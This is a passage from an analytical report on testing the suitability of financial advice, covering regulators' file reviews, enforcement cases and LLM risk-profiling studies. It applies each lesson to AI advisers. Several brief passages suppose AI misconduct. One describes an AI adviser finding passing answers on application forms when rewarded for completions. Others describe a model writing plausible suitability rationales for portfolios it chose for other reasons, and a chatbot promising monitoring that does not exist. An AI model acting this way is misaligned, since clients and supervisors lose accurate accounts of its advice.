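In its 2011 review of risk profiling, the FSA looked for such causes in 366 files that it had judged unsuitable between March 2008 and September 2010. In 199 of them, or 54%, the investment did not match the customer's attitude to risk. All 366 files had already failed, and the FSA had sometimes focused on higher-risk firms, so the 54% isn't a failure rate for British advice. Some files also came from special reviews, including one of structured products backed by Lehman Brothers, the American bank that collapsed in 2008. The FSA used "attitude to risk" to cover both tolerance and capacity,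 so the figure doesn't show how often advisers exceeded a client's capacity for loss.

The FSA's review examined 11 risk-profiling tools and found that nine had a high probability of misjudging a customer's risk in certain circumstances. It considered how the tools would treat possible customers, but did not examine the tools' psychological basis or the market assumptions in those that choose portfolios. One firm had a good way to catch such errors. It compared the spread of customers across risk categories with the spread it expected from its customer base, and counted how many customers ended up in a different category from the one the tool indicated. The operator of an AI adviser could copy both checks cheaply.

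Some failures had little to do with measuring attitude to risk. Some firms did not consider whether a customer should repay debts before investing, or chose investments that did not give her access to her money when she needed it. Others had no reliable way to identify people who should stay in cash. An AI adviser might make any of these mistakes even if it judged a client's appetite for risk perfectly.

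The FSA finalised its guidance on 21 March 2011, according to Mondaq's *Assessing investment suitability*. RPC's *What is suitability?*, a law firm commentary, suggested that the guidance might encourage paternalism, since customers apparently should not be allowed to exceed their capacity for risk even if they wanted to. It also raised a case the FSA had not discussed, in which a client can bear little risk but needs to take more to reach her goals. If the 62-year-old hopes to turn her $150,000 into $260,000 in three years, a portfolio that protects her money is very unlikely to get her there. I think the limit should still hold, but the adviser also has to tell her that the goal is probably out of reach.

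In its *Assessing Suitability Review*, which started in April 2016, the FCA tried to measure the quality of advice across the whole sector. Its staff assessed 1,142 pieces of advice from 656 firms, a sample the FCA called statistically robust. They rated 93.1% suitable, 4.3% unsuitable and 2.5% unclear. If every piece of advice counted equally, about 49 were rated unsuitable, and the random sampling error on the 4.3% would be roughly one percentage point either way.

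The same files did much worse on disclosure, meaning what firms tell clients about matters such as charges. International Adviser's *UK advice provides unacceptable disclosure* reports that disclosure was unacceptable in 41.7% of files and uncertain in 5.4%. Since 93.1% of the files contained suitable advice, at least a third combined suitable advice with unacceptable disclosure. A supervisor therefore can't judge the quality of a firm's advice by the quality of its disclosure.

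Out-Law News reports that 97% of advice from restricted firms, which recommend from a limited range of products or providers, was suitable, against 90.8% at independent firms. The shorter product list may explain the difference, but restricted firms may also have had clients with simpler needs. In either case, a short list would make an AI adviser easier to test.

Where advice failed, the problems were familiar. According to Financial Institutions News, some firms had still not dealt with the limitations of their risk-profiling tools six years after the FSA's warning. Others had told clients to give up valuable guarantees without good reason.

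The review took about 13 months from start to publication. The FCA spent only £7,662 on external consultants because its own staff did the work as part of normal supervision, according to its *Freedom of Information* (2017) response. A popular AI adviser could hold 1,142 conversations in a morning, so supervisors will probably need software to choose which ones to read.

### Pension transfers and the unclear files

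The 93% figure may also overstate how suitable the sector's advice was. In the trade article *Improving Advice Suitability*, Davies objects that the figure was weighted towards simpler advice, and that only about half of the advice on defined-benefit pension transfers was suitable. A defined-benefit pension pays a guaranteed income for life. A client who transfers out gives up that guarantee for a sum she has to invest, and usually can't reverse the decision.

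In October 2017 the FCA reported on 88 recommendations to transfer. It rated 47% suitable, 17% unsuitable and 36% unclear. The true share of unsuitable advice could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 53%, depending on how many of the unclear files involved bad advice. The same calculation for the sector-wide review gives a range of only 4.3% to 6.8%, so the unclear files make little difference there. For transfers, the range is too wide to tell whether bad advice was fairly common or the norm.

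An unclear file may reasonably count as a failure. In Europe, a firm that lacks the necessary information must not make a recommendation, so a file with a major gap may record a breach even if the advice was good. But sometimes the adviser asked the right questions and kept poor notes. If an AI adviser stores every conversation, a gap in the transcript is much stronger evidence that it never asked than a gap in a human adviser's notes would be.

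European supervisors also launched a coordinated check on suitability in February 2020, with results in July 2021, according to PwC Legal's *ESMA publishes final Guidelines on appropriateness and execution-only requirements under MiFID II* (2022). ESMA found that firms complied adequately with the older requirements, such as understanding clients and products, but had more trouble with newer duties, including suitability reports and comparing equivalent products by cost and complexity.

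### American examinations

The SEC's examiners inspect firms and send a deficiency letter when they find problems. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) describes the process set out in the agency's new handbook. A firm generally has two weeks to produce the first set of documents and 30 days to answer a deficiency letter. Examiners expect most required records to be readily available. An AI adviser's operator would struggle to meet those deadlines if it first had to reconstruct which model had advised a client two years earlier.

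In November 2021 the examiners published a risk alert on firms that give advice electronically, including robo-advisers. Nearly all the firms they had examined received deficiency letters. Some relied on questionnaires with too few questions, and many did not test whether their platforms' advice fit clients' objectives. However, many of the problems concerned marketing or compliance procedures, so the share of firms that received letters is a poor measure of how much of the advice was unsuitable.

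Automated advice remained an SEC examination priority for fiscal 2026, with examiners to assess whether algorithms produce recommendations that fit investors' profiles (Mayer Brown, 2025). *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026) reports one law firm's view that the focus for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, has moved from what firms claim about their AI to how they protect themselves against AI-enabled threats, such as deepfake voices.

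That shift doesn't exempt AI advisers from the ordinary checks on advice. *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that examiners plan to assess whether a product's liquidity, volatility, time horizon and costs, including exit costs, fit the client's profile. At brokers, they will look more closely at recommendations to older investors. Examiners are also asking how firms train and supervise staff who use AI, according to *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (InvestmentNews, 2026). The SEC (2026) stresses that its list of priorities is not exhaustive.

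The examiners will use AI too. Hunter notes that the tools are meant to supplement their judgment rather than replace it. The tools may let examiners read far more files, which would help with firms that give millions of pieces of advice.

### Overrides and insistent clients

European rules give a client little room to override the suitability test when receiving advice. ESMA says that even a change to her sustainability preferences should apply only to the recommendation in question, not to her general profile. A signed agreement can't reduce the firm's responsibility for the assessment. If she proposes an unsuitable trade herself and wants to go ahead without advice, under ESMA's briefing, supervisors should ask how the firm decided that allowing the trade was in her best interests.

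The FCA's handbook defines an insistent client as one who has received a recommendation, decides to do something different and wants the firm to arrange it. The firm should tell the client clearly that it has not recommended the transaction, why it hasn't and what the risks are. It should also keep the client's acknowledgement, in the client's own words where possible, that the transaction goes against the firm's advice and that the client asked for it.

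British law requires people with defined-benefit pensions worth more than £30,000 to take advice before transferring, but they do not have to follow it. Until the FCA banned the practice for most clients in October 2020, many advisers charged only if the transfer went ahead, so an adviser who recommended staying in the pension earned nothing unless the client insisted on leaving. Some advisers routinely advised against the transfer, had the client sign a standard letter insisting on it, and then arranged it anyway.

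An acknowledgement in the client's own words is harder to mass-produce, but a chatbot could defeat the purpose by offering to draft it. A better record would show that the client understood the particular loss she was risking. Before the 62-year-old put everything in stocks, for example, she might have to explain how she would manage if she were $50,000 short in three years. The operator should also count how often clients override the system. If half of them insist on the same product, the system is probably steering them towards it.

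### What a file cannot show

A dishonest insistent-client file can look perfect, with a sound recommendation, a list of risks and a signature, and so can a dishonest file for ordinary advice. If an adviser persuades the 62-year-old to say that she needs only $100,000, the file may be complete and consistent, and an all-stock portfolio will match it. A reviewer who reads only the file would probably rate the advice suitable.

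Careless firms are easier to catch because they can leave contradictions in their files. WealthBriefingAsia mentions an FCA example of contradictory information at a wealth manager, where a note in a client's file stated that the portfolio had no specific purpose. The contradiction gave the reviewer a reason to ask questions, but a firm that tidies its files before an inspection may remove such clues.

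Supervisors can find out what files leave out by observing advice as it happens. Stott's *Are you sending clients in the right direction?* describes how the FSA used mystery shopping to check whether customers were receiving suitable investment advice. Mystery shoppers can hear leading questions that aren't recorded in the file. But the method is expensive, and shoppers can't easily pose as clients with complicated finances.

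Written reasons deserve even less trust when the adviser is an AI, because a language model can produce a fluent suitability report for almost any portfolio, including one it chose for some other reason. The full transcript is better evidence because it shows whether the client mentioned the $150,000 and what the system did next. If the firm has kept the same version of the system, a reviewer can also rerun the conversation with only that fact changed and see whether the advice changes.

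## Where enforcement cases show the tests failing

Enforcement investigators can check whether a client's file describes the client accurately, which a reviewer who sees only the file cannot do. In the sales that led to the SEC's *In the Matter of Emerson Equity, LLC* (2025), a brokerage's forms listed all ten customers as having more than ten years' experience with derivatives and venture capital, but at least four of them did not know what those products were.

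Enforcement cases show how bad advice passed a suitability test, and usually which step failed. The client's profile may have been false, or the firm may not have understood the product. Sometimes the firm had the facts but missed an obvious mismatch between the client and the product. In other cases the harm came from a series of trades taken together, or from software that did not do what the firm had promised.

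### Contradictory answers accepted

An American brokerage firm must approve a customer's account before she can trade options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price before a set date. An option can expire worthless, and some strategies can lose more than the customer put in. FINRA's options rule requires the firm to learn her age, income, net worth, objectives and experience, and to consider them along with anything else it knows about her. The rule applies even if the firm recommends nothing. Approval therefore tests eligibility rather than suitability, but it relies on much the same information about the customer.

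Webull, a trading app for people who choose their own investments, left approvals for options trading to software from December 2019. Customers needed at least three years of options experience to trade spreads, which combine several options. FINRA's 2023 settlement with Webull, a *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver, and Consent*, describes a customer who applied on his 18th birthday and reported one to two years of experience. The software rejected him, then approved him two days later when he reported more than five years. Another customer, aged 19, was rejected five times within a week after answering "1-2 years", then approved immediately after claiming more than five.

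Webull's software checked only the newest questionnaire and did not compare the answers with earlier applications or the customer's age. Customers must be 18 to open an account, so nobody under 21 could have had the three years' experience required for spreads, yet Webull approved more than 2,500 people under 21 to trade them. A programming error also let through more than 9,000 customers who had reported no investment experience, which should have disqualified them from even the simplest options.

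These two faults call for different tests. The 9,000 approvals broke a rule that Webull had written, so a single trial application from an invented customer with no experience would have exposed the error, which lasted 11 months. With the under-21s, the software applied the three-year rule to whatever the customer claimed, so no trial of that rule would have revealed a problem unless someone compared the claim with a date of birth. A tool that Webull added in May 2021 could not reveal this problem either, because the firm used it only to verify that the approval system was working as intended.

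Staff also reviewed fewer than 100 accounts a month, even in months when the software approved tens or hundreds of thousands. A sample that small can still be useful. If 1% of approvals were bad, a random sample of 100 would include at least one bad approval about 63% of the time. Reviewers would have recognised it only if they looked at the customer's age and earlier answers.

From August 2021, Webull limited how often customers could apply, restricted large increases in claimed experience and checked customers under 25 more closely. An age check works well as a fixed limit because no other answer can make up for an impossible one. A changed answer is harder to handle because some customers misread the question the first time, so it makes more sense to hold the application until somebody has asked about the change than to reject it permanently. An AI adviser that fills in forms for its clients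 would need such a check even more, because it might find the passing answer faster than the 19-year-old did if its developer rewarded it for completed applications.

Webull accepted a censure and a $3 million fine, which also covered its handling of complaints, without admitting the findings. In December 2020 the firm received more than 88,000 written customer messages, and its list of complaint keywords flagged 15 of them. Only a small number of the wrongly approved customers traded options at a level they did not qualify for, so the number of bad approvals greatly overstates the harm.

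Robinhood, a larger trading app, had a similar problem. In 2021 FINRA found that its "option account approval bots" had often relied on inconsistent or illogical information and had approved thousands of customers who failed the firm's criteria or whose accounts contained warning signs. Robinhood paid a $57 million fine, FINRA's largest ever, and about $12.6 million in restitution, again without admitting the charges. But the case also covered misleading information, system outages and unreported complaints. At least $12 million of the restitution went to customers harmed by the misstatements and outages, so the total is a poor measure of customers' losses from the bad approvals.

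Some approvals may have been too generous even when customers answered honestly. In a complaint against Robinhood, the Massachusetts Securities Division, a state regulator, alleged that about 68% of the firm's Massachusetts customers with options approval had reported no or limited investment experience. A consistency check would not have prevented these approvals. Some of these customers may have qualified for basic options under the firm's criteria, which would call the criteria into question.

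### A product the brokers had not studied

The SEC's first substantive case under Regulation Best Interest concerned L Bonds, which GWG Holdings sold through brokers across the country. No agency rated the bonds, and investors had no market in which to resell them. Investors had no right to their money before the bond matured, except in cases of death, bankruptcy or total permanent disability. GWG warned in its prospectus that the bonds suited only people with substantial resources and no need for liquidity. It stopped paying in January 2022 and filed for bankruptcy that April. According to InvestmentNews' *The GWG Holdings saga*, the Justice Department puts investors' losses at $1 billion.

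In June 2022 the SEC charged Western International Securities and five of its brokers (SEC, 2022). The firm had sold $13.3 million of L Bonds between July 2020 and April 2021, many of them to people with fixed incomes and a moderate risk tolerance. The SEC alleged that the brokers had not done enough to understand the bonds and had no reasonable basis for recommending them to at least seven customers.

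All five brokers had taken a training course on L Bonds, but four of them were trained on an earlier issue of the bonds, according to ThinkAdvisor's *In First Reg BI Action, SEC Hits BD Over Sales* (2022), a trade press report that quotes the complaint. The brokers got their knowledge of the bonds from GWG and its sales representatives. A compliance system that recorded only "training completed" would have passed all five. A better system would have tied the training to the current prospectus and required an assessment by somebody other than the seller.

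An AI adviser could easily make the same mistake. GWG used to buy life insurance policies from their owners, but after deals in 2018 and 2019 it moved into providing cash to holders of illiquid investments. A language model that had learned about the company from older documents might confidently describe its old business as its current one. The model's developer could require it to retrieve the current prospectus before recommending any product, and to recommend nothing if it can't find one.

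When charged, Western said it believed it had complied. It settled two years later without admitting the allegations. The SEC (2024) announced penalties of $160,000 for the firm and $12,500 for each broker. The firm and the brokers also had to give up commissions or fees. The firm's penalty was about 1.2% of its sales of the bonds. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the brokers had understood the product.

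### False profiles and a missing limit

The SEC's August 2025 case against Emerson Equity involved the same bonds but a different failure. The SEC found that Emerson and one of its brokers had no reasonable basis to think the bonds were in the best interest of the ten customers, but it did not charge Emerson with misunderstanding the bonds.

Emerson's detailed questionnaire covered income, liquid net worth, experience, cash needs and time horizon. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Tony Barouti* (2025), the companion order against the broker, he usually went through the forms with customers and completed them himself. He ticked every box about high risk tolerance, cash needs and experience, then sent the forms out for signature. Another mandatory question would not have helped, because the person making the sale was answering the questions. A firm could catch this by comparing answers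 across clients. When ten clients in a row, most of them at or near retirement age, all claim extensive experience in every asset class, the firm should call a few of them.

The financial details on the forms should have been enough to stop most of these sales anyway. One 70-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a liquid net worth of $250,000 put $180,000 into a seven-year bond. An 85-year-old put in $200,000 out of $500,000, also for seven years. InvestmentNews reports that most brokerages limit alternative investments to about 10% of a customer's net worth. Applying different limits to the ten purchases in the SEC order gives the following results.

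| Most the customer may put in L Bonds, as a share of liquid net worth | Purchases blocked |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 of 10 |
| 20% | 5 of 10 |
| 25% | 4 of 10 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 |

The order lists only sales that the SEC considered bad, so it makes a 10% limit look excellent without showing how many sensible purchases the same limit would have blocked. The limit's effect also depends heavily on whether it is a percentage of net worth or of liquid assets. A customer with $250,000 in liquid assets and a $550,000 house has a net worth of $800,000. A limit of 10% of net worth would let her buy $80,000 of L Bonds, which is 32% of her liquid assets.

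The 62-year-old needs $150,000 of her $200,000 in three years, so she can't put more than $50,000 into a five-year bond that she has no right to redeem early, even if she is certain that the issuer will pay. Her capacity for loss is also $50,000, so the limit is the same if the bond might become worthless. That is 25% of her savings, half of what she could hold in stocks if stocks might halve in value. A general limit of 10% could still be sensible in addition to this limit, because it also protects clients who have forgotten to mention a need.

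Emerson had written procedures for Regulation Best Interest, but they only restated the regulation and gave brokers no guidance on how to evaluate a customer's profile. A developer who tells a language model to act in the client's best interest and consider her whole profile is giving it much the same procedure. The instruction may improve the advice, but a tester can't use it to decide whether $180,000 out of $250,000 should pass.

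Emerson paid a $100,000 penalty and about $5,000 in disgorgement and interest. The broker, Barouti, had to pay $50,000 plus about $62,600. The ten customers had invested just over $1 million, so even if they received all of these payments, they would recover about 22 cents per dollar invested.

### A mismatch in plain sight

NHFA, a British firm that HSBC bought in 2005, advised elderly people on paying for long-term care. Its clients were almost 83 on average. Between 2005 and 2010 it advised 2,485 of them to put about £285 million into market-linked products, typically investment bonds. These are life insurance contracts that invest a lump sum, and clients should usually hold them for at least five years so that growth can cover the charges. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2011) describes a client who bought an investment bond at 94, with a life expectancy of three years and three months.

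A computer could have caught that sale by comparing two numbers, but the same check would have missed much of what went wrong. NHFA recorded an average life expectancy of up to nine years, so many clients would have passed. A client with a life expectancy of six years would also pass, though she might have a nearly even chance of dying within five.

An outside firm examined in detail a smaller set of files, for 21 clients whom NHFA had advised to buy market-linked products. It concluded that 11 should have bought nothing and five should have bought something else. In three cases the product was right but the client had kept too little in savings, and in one the planned withdrawals were unsuitable. Only one client had received wholly suitable advice. HSBC had chosen these files as typical of the bad sales, so they show why advice failed but not how often. A wider review found unsuitable sales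 in 367 of 421 files, or 87%.

Cash needs were a recurring problem. After buying a bond, one client had only enough on deposit to pay for 14 months of care, so had to withdraw 12% of the original investment each year. NHFA also projected growth of 6% a year where 4% or less would often have been appropriate. If a client puts £100,000 into a bond and withdraws £12,000 at the end of each year, the money lasts nearly 12 years at 6% but only a little over 10 at 4%, before any charges. Projecting 6% where 4% is appropriate would therefore overstate how long the money lasts by about a year and a half, which is a serious error for someone paying care fees.

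A better specification would have started from the care bill. The adviser would have set aside cash for several years of fees, made a cautious projection of the withdrawals, including charges, and only then considered a bond for the rest. NHFA's advisers also needed to know whose attitude to risk they were recording. Relatives often arranged the sale under a power of attorney, and some files did not make clear whether "low to medium" described the client or the relative. That rating seems to have been a default in many files.

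Until March 2009, NHFA's compliance team checked every case before it went to the product provider and still missed the problem, whereas Webull's reviewers had looked at too few accounts. HSBC was reassured by NHFA's checks and did not examine them until July 2009. An AI adviser's operator could make the same mistake by having a second model approve every recommendation, if that model shares the first one's assumptions.

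The FSA fined HSBC £10.5 million, reduced from £15 million because the bank settled early. HSBC estimated that it would pay clients about £29.3 million, roughly a tenth of what they had invested. It had found the failings itself and agreed the facts, and the FSA concluded that the breaches were neither deliberate nor reckless. HSBC and NHFA had received no complaint that anyone had to leave a care home because of the advice.

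### Trades that add up

In a 2024 order, the SEC described how a broker named Kennedy day-traded options in 19 customer accounts between July 2020 and July 2021. Several customers had little or no experience trading stocks, had never traded options and did not understand the strategy. Most had a moderate or conservative risk profile on their account forms.

The case shows why a firm needs to check the strategy as well as the individual order, although it doesn't cleanly show harmless trades adding up to a harmful series, since a single speculative option might already be a poor fit for a conservative client. Suppose an agentic adviser may risk up to $5,000 on any one trade for the 62-year-old. Each trade looks modest next to her $200,000, but ten trades that each lost the full $5,000 would use up the $50,000 she can afford to lose, and an eleventh would take money she needs. A limit that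 resets with every trade doesn't protect her, so the system has to subtract each loss from the amount she can still afford to lose.

Switching between mutual funds can do similar damage and be harder to notice. A broker can often find a plausible reason to prefer one fund to another, and each purchase may carry a sales charge. A client who moves $100,000 three times and pays 5% each time is left with about $85,700, before any gain or loss in the funds. A reviewer who checked only the third switch would compare a charge of about $4,500 with the new fund's expected advantages. The reviewer would need the client's trading history to learn that she had already paid nearly $10,000 for the first two switches.

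### Promises the software did not keep

Some failures have nothing to do with the client profile. In December 2018 the SEC settled with Wealthfront, a robo-adviser that offered tax-loss harvesting, which means selling investments that have fallen in value so that the client can use the loss to reduce her taxes. American tax law disallows the loss if the sale is a wash sale, meaning that she buys a substantially identical investment within 30 days before or after it. Wealthfront told clients that it would monitor their accounts for wash sales, but for more than three years it did not. According to the SEC, wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts that used the strategy. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty.

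The firm's own description of its service was already a specification, and a daily search for matching purchases would have tested it. An AI adviser makes more promises, and its developer may not know what they are. A chatbot might tell the 62-year-old that it will watch her $150,000 and warn her if the money is at risk. If no part of the system does that, the firm has made a promise it can't keep. The chatbot's operator could search transcripts for such promises and either build the feature or stop the model from offering it.

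A much larger settlement concerned a rule that the software did follow. In June 2022 three Charles Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million over the cash in their robo-adviser's portfolios. Schwab had told clients that a disciplined method set the amount of cash. The SEC found that, according to Schwab's own data, holding the cash would earn clients less for the same risk under most market conditions. Schwab made money by moving the cash to its affiliated bank, which lent it out.

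A fixed limit such as a minimum cash holding might be excellent for the 62-year-old, but a firm can also choose a limit because it is profitable. For every fixed limit in an AI adviser, the developer should be able to name the client need it protects and explain how the number follows from that need.

### A test the law did not define

An Australian regulator sued a lender over its automated loan test and lost. The law required lenders to assess whether a loan would be unsuitable for the borrower. A loan was unsuitable if, among other things, the borrower would probably be unable to repay it, or could repay it only with substantial hardship. The rule covers lending rather than investment advice, but it raises the same question of how software must use a client's facts.

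Between December 2011 and March 2015, Westpac, a large bank, made 261,987 home loans that its software had conditionally approved. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (2020) describes how the software assessed applicants. They declared their monthly living expenses on a form, but the software ignored those figures when calculating whether they could afford the repayments and used a statistical benchmark of modest household spending instead. In about 20% of the loans, the borrower had declared expenses above the benchmark.

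The declared expenses affected one other rule. If they exceeded 70% of the applicant's income, a credit officer would assess the application by hand. A hypothetical borrower with an income of A$8,000 a month shows how someone could pass both tests.

| Monthly amounts | Using the benchmark | Using declared expenses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | A$8,000 | A$8,000 |
| Repayments on the new loan | A$4,000 | A$4,000 |
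| Other commitments and safety margin | A$700 | A$700 |
| Living expenses | A$2,500 | A$4,500 |
| Left over | A$800 | −A$1,200 |

The applicant's declared expenses are 56% of her income, so the 70% rule does not send her to a credit officer. The software approves a loan that she can't afford unless she spends less.

The regulator, ASIC, argued that Westpac had not assessed these borrowers at all, because it had disregarded the spending they reported. The trial judge, Perram, disagreed. According to the law firm Piper Alderman, he gave the example of a person who dines every day on wagyu beef and fine shiraz. That person could eat more modestly to pay for a house without substantial hardship, so their current food bill does not show whether the loan is unsuitable. Perram read the law as banning unsuitable loans and leaving the method of assessment to the lender.

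ASIC appealed and lost by two judges to one. Hilder and Standen (2020) explain in *ASIC's appeal against the Wagyu and Shiraz responsible lending decision has failed* that both majority judges found no basis in the statute for such a prescriptive reading. One of them, Gleeson, pointed out that ASIC had not identified a single unsuitable loan among the 261,987. She also noted that requiring a lender to "take account of" information could mean that the lender must consider it or that the lender must include it in the calculation.

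The dissenting judge, Middleton, thought the law required an assessment of the particular borrower. Some people can't or won't cut their spending, and a lender can't identify them from a benchmark. He also rejected the idea that the 70% rule solved this problem, since it didn't account for the repayments on the new loan. His argument seems the stronger one as a matter of design. The hypothetical borrower has to find A$1,200 a month, and whether that causes hardship depends on whether she currently spends it on wagyu or on medicine. The bank had her answers and could have asked which it was.

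Middleton and Gleeson agreed on another part of the case, which concerned 154,351 loans on which the borrower paid only interest at first and more later. On one of these loans, the later repayments would be A$7,709 a month, but Westpac tested whether the borrower could afford A$6,267, what she would have paid each month by repaying the loan evenly over its full term. Both judges accepted this as a legitimate way to estimate repayments. A borrower who could afford A$6,267 but not A$7,709 would have passed the test.

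The statute allowed the government to make regulations specifying particular inquiries, but none settled these questions. *ASIC concedes to Westpac responsible lending ruling* (Simpkins, 2020) reports that ASIC decided not to take the case to the High Court.

An instruction to an AI adviser to take account of the client's expenses has the same ambiguity Gleeson noticed. A model could mention the expenses in its reasoning, give them almost no influence and arguably comply. A testable instruction would specify the calculation and what to do when the figures conflict. For example, it could require the adviser to use the higher of the benchmark and the declared amount, and to ask the client which expenses she could cut before it relies on a lower figure.

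### Settlements, selection and timing

Westpac offered A$35 million to settle its case, but Perram rejected the deal in November 2018, according to Banking Day, an Australian news service. If he had approved it, the case would probably now serve as evidence that lenders must use declared expenses, a rule the courts went on to reject. Robinhood, Webull, Western and Emerson all settled without admitting wrongdoing. Their cases are good evidence of what a regulator will object to, and the facts are often detailed and hard to explain away, but a settlement does not show that a court would have read the rule the same way.

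Regulators also choose which cases to bring. The L Bond cases are numerous partly because GWG collapsed. Besides Western and Emerson, the SEC (2024) settled with the brokerage Lion Street Financial over the same bonds and brought a case against an individual broker in Wisconsin. Because these cases all involve one product, they are weaker evidence of a general pattern than as many cases about unrelated products would be. If GWG had kept paying interest, some of the recommendations might never have attracted attention, although they would have been just as unsuitable when the brokers made them.

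Luck can make advice look worse than it was or hide a bad test for years. Developers can avoid this bias by testing recommendations against the facts available when they were made. A test suite containing only products that later failed would teach a system to avoid those products, but would do little to measure whether the system respects a client's need for cash.

The focus of the SEC's AI examinations also appears to have shifted since the agency got a new chairman in April 2025. It still brought the Emerson case that August, so it has not abandoned suitability. But if it brings fewer cases about automated advice in the next few years, the reason could be its priorities rather than better advice. State regulators may fill some of the gap. In April 2026, Texas ordered a brokerage and two individuals to refund certain clients over L Bond sales, after an investigation that began with a customer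 complaint (Texas State Securities Board, *Texas Deputy Securities Commissioner Orders Refund and Sanctions Firm and its Agents*, 2026).

Enforcement is slow, too. The SEC charged Western 14 months after the last sale in its complaint, but took more than four years to reach a settlement with Emerson. An AI adviser that began making a similar mistake today could advise a very large number of people before a regulator issued the first order describing it.

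## How reliably a client's risk profile can be measured

Emerson's broker filled in his customers' risk forms himself, but a profile can be wrong even when a client answers every question honestly. A question may be badly written, or the client may answer it differently next month. Any limit or weight based on that answer will carry the error into the advice.

### Bad questions and bad scoring

In 2015 an investor panel that advises the Ontario Securities Commission paid PlanPlus, a Canadian maker of financial planning software, to study how firms assess clients' risk profiles. The researchers judged 83% of the questionnaires they reviewed "not fit for purpose", according to the panel's annual report (Investor Advisory Panel, 2016). Investment Executive's *Risk-assessment tools inadequate, study finds* reports that they found too few questions, confusing wording and arbitrary scoring. More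 than half (55%) of the questionnaires had no way to identify very risk-averse clients who should hold only cash.

The 83% figure depends on what the researchers counted as fit, and a software company might gain from demand for better tools. The 55% figure is easier to check, since a reviewer only has to see whether any set of answers leads to an all-cash result. If none does, a client who refuses all risk will be told to buy something risky however she answers.

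No regulator in the survey gave firms clear guidance on how to combine the factors in a risk profile, and academics had not agreed on a method either. PlanPlus wanted regulators to define the components of risk, but it opposed making questionnaires mandatory because it saw too little evidence that any particular questionnaire would produce better recommendations than advisers do. The Investor Advisory Panel cites a mystery-shopping exercise in which advisers asked nothing about the client's circumstances in 29% of the visits that led to a recommendation.

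The FSA gave examples of bad questions in its 2011 review. One firm asked, in a single question, when customers needed their money back or needed to start receiving income from it, so someone who wanted income now and the capital in ten years had no good answer. Another asked customers whether they liked placing "some" of their money in risky investments, without saying how much money or how much risk.

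Scoring also caused problems. One firm let customers answer "neither yes or no" and scored this as a medium attitude to risk, so a customer who understood none of the questions could be rated a medium risk-taker. At another firm, one risk category allowed no shares and the next allowed more than half the portfolio in shares. The FSA also saw questionnaires in which a single answer could decide the category. If a firm had both of these last two faults, one different answer could move more than $100,000 of a client's $200,000 into shares.

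Replacing the form with a conversation may not make the assessment more accurate. Financial Planning's *Risky Business* describes research by Grable and Roszkowski, who found that assuming every client has average risk tolerance was more accurate than a typical planner's assessment. Clients' ratings of themselves were also often more accurate than planners' ratings. A developer whose AI adviser infers risk tolerance from conversation should check that its inferences are more accurate than assuming every client is average.

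*Investor Risk Profiling*, a brief from the CFA Institute Research Foundation, reports that questionnaires typically explain less than 15% of the variation in risky assets between investors. Even a perfect measure of risk tolerance would leave a lot unexplained, because people's holdings also depend on their wealth, their cash needs and how often they change their investments. A later publication from the foundation, *New Vistas in Risk Profiling*, criticises the industry for neglecting risk capacity while it works hard on measures of risk tolerance that look more precise than they are. That criticism seems right for the 62-year-old, because her ceiling on stocks doesn't depend on her taste for risk.

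### The same client, scored by bankers and models

Assessors can also disagree about a client even when they all have the same facts. *How good are LLMs in risk profiling?* (Hens and Nordlie, 2024) compared bankers with two chatbots on ten written client descriptions. About 48 bankers from one Swiss bank scored each client from 1 (least risk) to 5. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard each scored every client 16 times in October and November 2023.

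One client, a 24-year-old student, had inherited 350,000 francs and wanted to keep most of it as a backup for about three years. Different bankers gave this client every score from 1 to 5. Hens and Nordlie later convert a score of 1 to no stocks and a score of 5 to 100% stocks, so all or none of the inheritance could end up in stocks, depending on which banker the student met. ChatGPT's scores for any one client never varied by more than one point.

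A consistent assessor can still be wrong. Another client, a 23-year-old engineering student, had 50,000 francs and hoped to put about 80,000 into a start-up after finishing a master's degree. Both chatbots gave an average score of 4.4, against 3.2 from the bankers. The chatbots' scores seem to be based on the assumption that a young client has a long time horizon, although this one wanted the money soon after graduating. A widely used chatbot would repeat that mistake for every similar student, so it would affect more people than a banker's mistake, which is limited to one bank's clients.

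For half of the clients, Hens and Nordlie found no significant difference between the bankers and either chatbot. Assuming that the bankers' average was right, they estimated that the median loss from the differences was equivalent to about 0.1% a year in returns, roughly a tenth of what Swiss private banking clients pay for advice.

That measure understates the harm of large mistakes because it leaves out the client's spending needs. Under the paper's assumptions (stocks return 7% a year with 20% volatility, and safe assets return 2%), a client whose ideal share in stocks is *w*\* but who holds *w* loses 0.025 × (*w* − *w*\*)² ÷ *w*\* a year. If 50% is right for the 62-year-old, holding 75% costs her about 0.31%, or $625 a year. But if stocks halve, the same mistake leaves her $25,000 short of money she needs.

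The chatbots also explained their scores badly. They relied on general principles and missed details of the case, and Bard invented some facts, such as a stable income. Hens and Nordlie concluded that chatbots could offer a second opinion but not replace bankers. Both models are now three years old, so their explanations are weak evidence about current systems, and the disagreement among bankers is probably the more lasting result.

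Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI for Finance*, used a points formula as the standard instead of bankers. Their test, FinRiskEval, has 1,720 invented client profiles, with total scores that can run from −14 for the most conservative client to 28 for the most aggressive. The eight models' average scores for aggressive profiles were within about a point of the target, but their scores for conservative profiles were 7 to 13 points too high. Two models, GPT-4o mini and Mistral small, gave conservative clients an average score in the moderate band.

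That would be a worrying direction for errors, but the standard used to measure them is doubtful. Each band had a single target score, such as −5 for all conservative profiles, so part of the gap may reflect which profiles were in the band. The formula also adds tolerance and capacity together. An aggressive investment strategy adds 2 points and debts above 40% of assets subtract 2, so a client's appetite for risk exactly cancels her debts. The FSA had warned against combining tolerance and capacity in this way, and a model that departed from the formula might sometimes be giving better advice.

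FinRiskEval also tests whether a client's country or gender changes the score. Neither should, so this test doesn't depend on the formula being right. GPT-4o's average score ranged from 10.9 for Chinese profiles to 12.0 for Indonesian ones. Chawla and colleagues regard such inconsistencies as breaches of AI and financial rules. But a gap of about one point on a 42-point scale looks modest, and neither gender consistently scored higher. Asking each model about the same profile many times would help separate bias from random variation.

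### The same client, asked twice

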